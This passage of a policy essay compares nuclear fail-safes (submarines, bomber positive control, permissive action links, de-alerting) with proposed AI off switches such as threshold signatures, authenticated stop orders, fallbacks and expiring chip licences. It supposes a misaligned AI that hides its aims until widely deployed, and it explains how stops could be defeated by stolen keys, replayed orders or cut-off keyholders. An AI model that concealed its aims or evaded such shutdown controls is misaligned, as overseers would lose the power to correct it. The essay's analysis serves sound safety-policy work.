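A government may also need the off switch when no enemy has done anything. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, might conceal this until it was in wide use, and the government would then want to stop it quickly. Nuclear weapons pose no closely comparable problem. A missile can launch by accident, but it doesn't copy itself or resist being disarmed.

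Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of going seriously wrong, and an off switch would prevent the harm in 80% of those cases. Removing the switch adds 0.8 percentage points of risk a year, or nearly 8 points over ten years, even if no rival ever attacks. For removal to be worthwhile, its benefit against rivals would have to be larger than that added risk.

Governments would also struggle to improvise a remedy after something had gone wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a "robot insurgency". Participants stressed that the government needed to have a detailed response plan, resilient infrastructure and the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly before the crisis began.

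Most AI systems can't kill millions of people in an hour, so losing control of one would usually be less terrible than an accidental nuclear launch. Their owners can also test them and correct small mistakes, whereas nobody can rehearse a nuclear war with real missiles. But owners can correct a system only if they keep the power to stop and change it. A government that gave up this power to impress a rival would lose its best protection against unforeseen errors.

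### Promises to keep humans in control

Britain has declared the opposite aim. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Hendrycks and Khoja share that fear but would deter such development by threatening sabotage, while Burnham wants an international agreement.

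Britain's Prime Minister will use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to his office. He proposed four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

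The first guardrail would rule out an AI system that nobody can stop, whatever the strategic reason for it. Independent checks could also help with the problem of proof, since experts who visit a developer might at least confirm that a shutdown procedure exists and works on the day they test it. But the compact is still a proposal. The announcement focuses on developers, and a government that wanted to hide an unstoppable military system would probably not invite experts in.

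## Can a response be assured without giving up the power to stop it?

A doomsday machine prevents both the enemy and the owner from stopping retaliation, but deterrence usually requires only that the enemy be unable to stop it. In the earlier example of a decapitating strike, there was still a 45% chance that surviving officers would retaliate even though they were free to refuse, and anything over 1% was enough to deter the attacker. A designer can therefore try to keep the enemy from blocking the response while leaving the owner able to call it off.

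Whether a response can be both assured and stoppable depends largely on what the system does when no order reaches it. Under the original plan for Perimeter, the command rockets would have launched if the leaders were silent, while American bombers that received no order would have flown home.

### Submarines that can wait

A missile submarine at sea comes closest to achieving both aims, because the enemy cannot easily find it and its owner does not have to launch quickly.

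Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of finding and sinking each of eight submarines. If those chances are independent, it will sink all eight about once in 100 million attempts. A new sensor that exposed the whole fleet at once would be a much bigger danger than separate losses. Britain normally keeps one submarine at sea, and at the same odds an attacker would still face a 90% chance that it survived.

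This security is expensive. The twelve Columbia-class submarines that the US Navy is building will cost well over $100 billion. The Gatestone Institute, which opposes lower alert levels, points out that an enemy could target submarines in port, so a navy has to pay for more submarines than it can keep at sea. Seawater also blocks most radio signals, and the large transmitters that can reach a submerged submarine are easy targets. Because submarines protect the weapons but not the communications that carry the order to use them, governments also have reserve command posts or letters of last resort.

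### Bombers that turn back

Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, so the US Air Force wanted them in the air before anyone knew whether a warning was real. Its *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* explains that positive control made this possible because crews would turn back at a set point on their route unless they received a "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* compares this to a dead man's throttle, which stops a train if the driver lets go.

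The Air Force chief of staff wrote in a memo that on March 1, 1958 he had told Strategic Air Command to launch its alert bombers "automatically" in a defence emergency. The Air Force could still recall the bombers after take-off, and a person had to decide whether they would attack. He ruled out treating missiles the same way because they could not turn back and future radars would probably report false targets.

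Because the aircraft would turn back unless they received an order to attack, an enemy could have stopped the attack by jamming the radio or killing everyone with the authority to send that order. Even without interference, only 95% of the aircraft in the Air Force's tests received it. The chief of staff expected better equipment to bring this close to 100%.

He also thought that launching bombers on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". This was too optimistic, because Soviet officers who saw hundreds of bombers approaching could have taken them for an attack. Keeping armed aircraft in the air was also dangerous. In a trial called Head Start, from September to December 1958, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew continuously from Maine, according to the National Security Archive. Ten years later, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs on a similar patrol crashed near Thule in Greenland.

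The system tied up much of the force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scramble* reports that 11% of Strategic Air Command's 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers were on alert in 1957, and 33% by 1960. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, planners chose a goal of one-third after weighing training, manpower and logistics. Crews stayed on ground alert for 34 years, until President George H. W. Bush ended it in September 1991.

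### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962), President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people a lock should stop, but says the original worry was America's allies.

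According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always work when the president authorises it and never work otherwise. Locks help prevent unauthorised use but can also block an authorised launch, because somebody has to deliver the code. If only the leaders have the code, killing them disables the weapons. Giving it to more officers makes an attack on the leaders less useful but unauthorised use easier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device would increase both safety and readiness.

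A lock also doesn't prevent a leader from releasing the code because of a false alarm, since it gives a government more control over its own forces but no more time to decide.

### Would lower alert be safer?

A government could gain time by making its missiles slower to launch, which is known as de-alerting. According to a critic in War on the Rocks, a group led by General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, proposed removing warheads from missiles, taking targeting data offline, locking the missiles so that nobody could launch them within 72 hours, and restricting submarine patrols. A half-hour false alarm could not then cause a launch, because it would be over long before any missile was ready.

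The main objection to lower alert is that it could start a race to re-arm in a crisis. Suppose two states each need three days to make their missiles ready. Whichever finishes first can destroy the other's missiles while they are still disabled, so as soon as one side starts, the other has to hurry. In the earlier formula for deterrence, this raises W, the loss a government expects if it waits. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected lower alert for this reason, warning, in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), of giving an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

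This is a serious objection because the danger would come during a crisis, when war was already most likely. De-alerting might make an attack more likely then, even if it might also prevent an accident in calmer times.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, calls the re-alerting race a "myth". In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen and McKinzie (2013) argue that the case for high alert is circular, because each side keeps its forces on alert in response to the other. They conclude that states could lower alert levels in a secure and stable way.

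The best reply to the objection is that a state with submarines at sea doesn't need to win the race. Suppose it has 400 warheads on disabled silo missiles and 800 on those submarines. An enemy that finished first could destroy the 400 but would still face the 800, so it would gain little by attacking early. This reply fails if the submarines stand down as well. Restricting their patrols, as Cartwright's group proposed, would weaken the best argument for disabling the silo missiles. The objection also remains strong for any state whose weapons are all easy to find.

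Ford, writing for the Hudson Institute, suggests that both sides should worry less about alert levels and more about how much time leaders actually have to decide. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, people who fear a re-alerting race often want to keep launch on warning as an option but dislike relying on it, and would rather prevent accidents with backup sensors. Better sensors would help leaders recognise a false alarm, but only forces that can survive an attack make it safe to wait when the sensors disagree.

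### Four designs for an AI off switch

An AI system can be harder to stop than a bomber. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places to halt an AI agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them, and stopping the agent at one may leave it running at another. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible, and none in force covered the servers, the chips or the power supply.

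**Several authorised parties.** *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a scheme in which a set number of named people must sign before a halted AI agent can resume. Each person signs the software's record of what went wrong, together with a decision. When Fernandez tested a version that required two signatures, an attacker with one stolen key failed in all 2,000 attempts. The scheme controls only the restart, though the same signatures could authorise a stop. According to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), companies that hold digital assets already require several people to approve a transaction before a computer signs it.

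**Authenticated stop orders.** An enemy can easily turn off a system that obeys any plausible order to stop. Perez therefore wants a mechanism separate from the agent to check who sent an order and whether that person had the authority. The agent should not be able to judge the order or disable the mechanism. A signature alone is not enough, because an enemy could record a genuine order and resend it later. Fernandez's prototype prevents this for restarts by rejecting old messages and any message it has already accepted.

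The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut down a system after a serious incident. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials but would not need their consent. Leaving the decision to one person makes a stop quicker, but it also means an enemy would have to deceive or coerce only that person. The bill also has no rule on how a company should check that an order is genuine. Its sponsors introduced it in July, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

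**Fallback to a simpler system.** Stopping an AI system can leave its users defenceless. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models, one of them reserved for cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The last restrictions ended on July 1.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require the Secretary to consider whether companies must be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version. Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. Both ideas are still only proposals, though Microsoft's 2022 standard already asks developers to describe how they would roll a system back. The backup has to be good enough that an enemy gains little by forcing the state to use it, and it must not share the fault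 that made the stop necessary.

**Shutdown unless somebody renews permission.** Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into every AI chip. Each would work as follows:

1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever grants permission.
2. That authority signs a licence valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
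4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

A thief would have to bypass most of these circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a modern AI chip. He chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

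Like the bombers, the chips stop if no message arrives, so an enemy could shut them down by cutting them off from the authority. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact. But a system that went wrong could then also run for days, unless the owner had another way to stop it. An enemy who destroyed every signing key would stop the chips for good, and one who stole the keys could license the chips forever. Petrie would therefore keep backups of the keys and require several parties to sign.

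Two other proposals are similar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents expiring licences as a pause button for governments, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would let a chip with an expired licence run slowly instead of stopping.

| Design | Closest example | Status at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several authorised parties | Fernandez's signatures for restarting an agent | Prototype for AI; similar approvals in use for digital assets |
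| Authenticated stop orders | Perez's proposal | On paper, though the cryptography is standard |
| Fallback | Backup provision in the U.S. House of Representatives bill | On paper as a legal duty; rollback plans in one company's standard |
| Shutdown unless renewed | Petrie's security circuits | On paper |

### Two keys out of three

Suppose a state uses an AI system to defend its power grid. The system blocks attacks and can disable the machines they come from. Three officials hold keys, and controlling the system takes two keys. The state could let the system run until two keyholders sign a stop order, or let it run only while two keep renewing its permission. In the table, the enemy goes after the keys and not the computers.

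| | Runs until two keyholders sign a stop order | Runs only while two keyholders renew permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the enemy must do to disable it | Steal two keys, or trick or force two keyholders into signing | Keep two keyholders from renewing until the permission expires |
| What the owner must do to stop it | Reach two keyholders and get both to sign | Get two keyholders to withhold renewal, then wait |
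| If two keyholders die and their keys are lost | Neither the owner nor the enemy can order a stop | It stops when the permission expires, even during an attack |
| If the enemy copies two keys | The enemy can stop it, and so can the owner | The enemy can keep it running against the owner's wishes |

If a state loses two keyholders, it may be unable to stop a system that runs until ordered to stop, or a system that needs renewal may shut off just when the state is under attack. The state has to decide in advance which would be worse.

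Requiring two of three keys can still be better than relying on one person. Suppose the owner has a 95% chance of reaching each keyholder in time, the enemy has a 10% chance of stealing each key, and all these chances are independent. For the system that waits for a stop order, the results are:

| Keys needed | Owner can stop it | Enemy can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only key | 95% | 10% |
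| Any one of three | 99.99% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.1% |

Letting any two of three keyholders stop the response makes stopping it easier for the owner and harder for the enemy than relying on a single key. The advantage is smaller if one event, such as a strike on the building where they work, can affect all three keyholders.

Requiring all three keys is safest against theft, but one mistake can then block everyone. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its online election among three trustees and needed all three parts to read the result. One trustee lost his part, so the association had to hold the election again (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). For the new vote it required only two of the three parts, which meant that two trustees could now collude.

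The state could also let any one keyholder stop the counterattacks but require two to stop the blocking. An enemy who stole one key could then end the counterattacks, but the grid would still have its defences. This would work only if engineers had built the two functions to run independently.

### How long should a stop take?

An enemy may try to use any stop that the owner can use quickly, such as a destruct device on a missile. Delaying the stop gives the other keyholders time to cancel a false stop order, but it also lets a faulty system run longer.

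Let f be the yearly chance of a false stop order, F the harm it would do, and c the chance that somebody cancels it during the delay. Let g be the yearly chance that the system goes wrong and the owner needs to stop it, h the harm it then does per hour, and d the delay in hours. A delay reduces expected harm only when

fcF > ghd.

Suppose f is 2%, F is 100, g is 1% and h is 10. If a one-hour delay catches half of the false orders, it prevents 1 unit of expected harm a year and adds 0.1. If a 24-hour delay catches 90% of them, it prevents 1.8 units but adds 2.4, so it is worse than no delay. If the faulty system did harm ten times as fast, even the one-hour delay would add as much harm as it prevented.

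The same problem affects a rule for lost keyholders. The state could let the last keyholder stop the system alone after 24 hours without contact with the other two. This would restore control after a disaster, though a faulty system could run for a day first. An enemy with one stolen key could also use the rule by cutting off the other two keyholders for a day.
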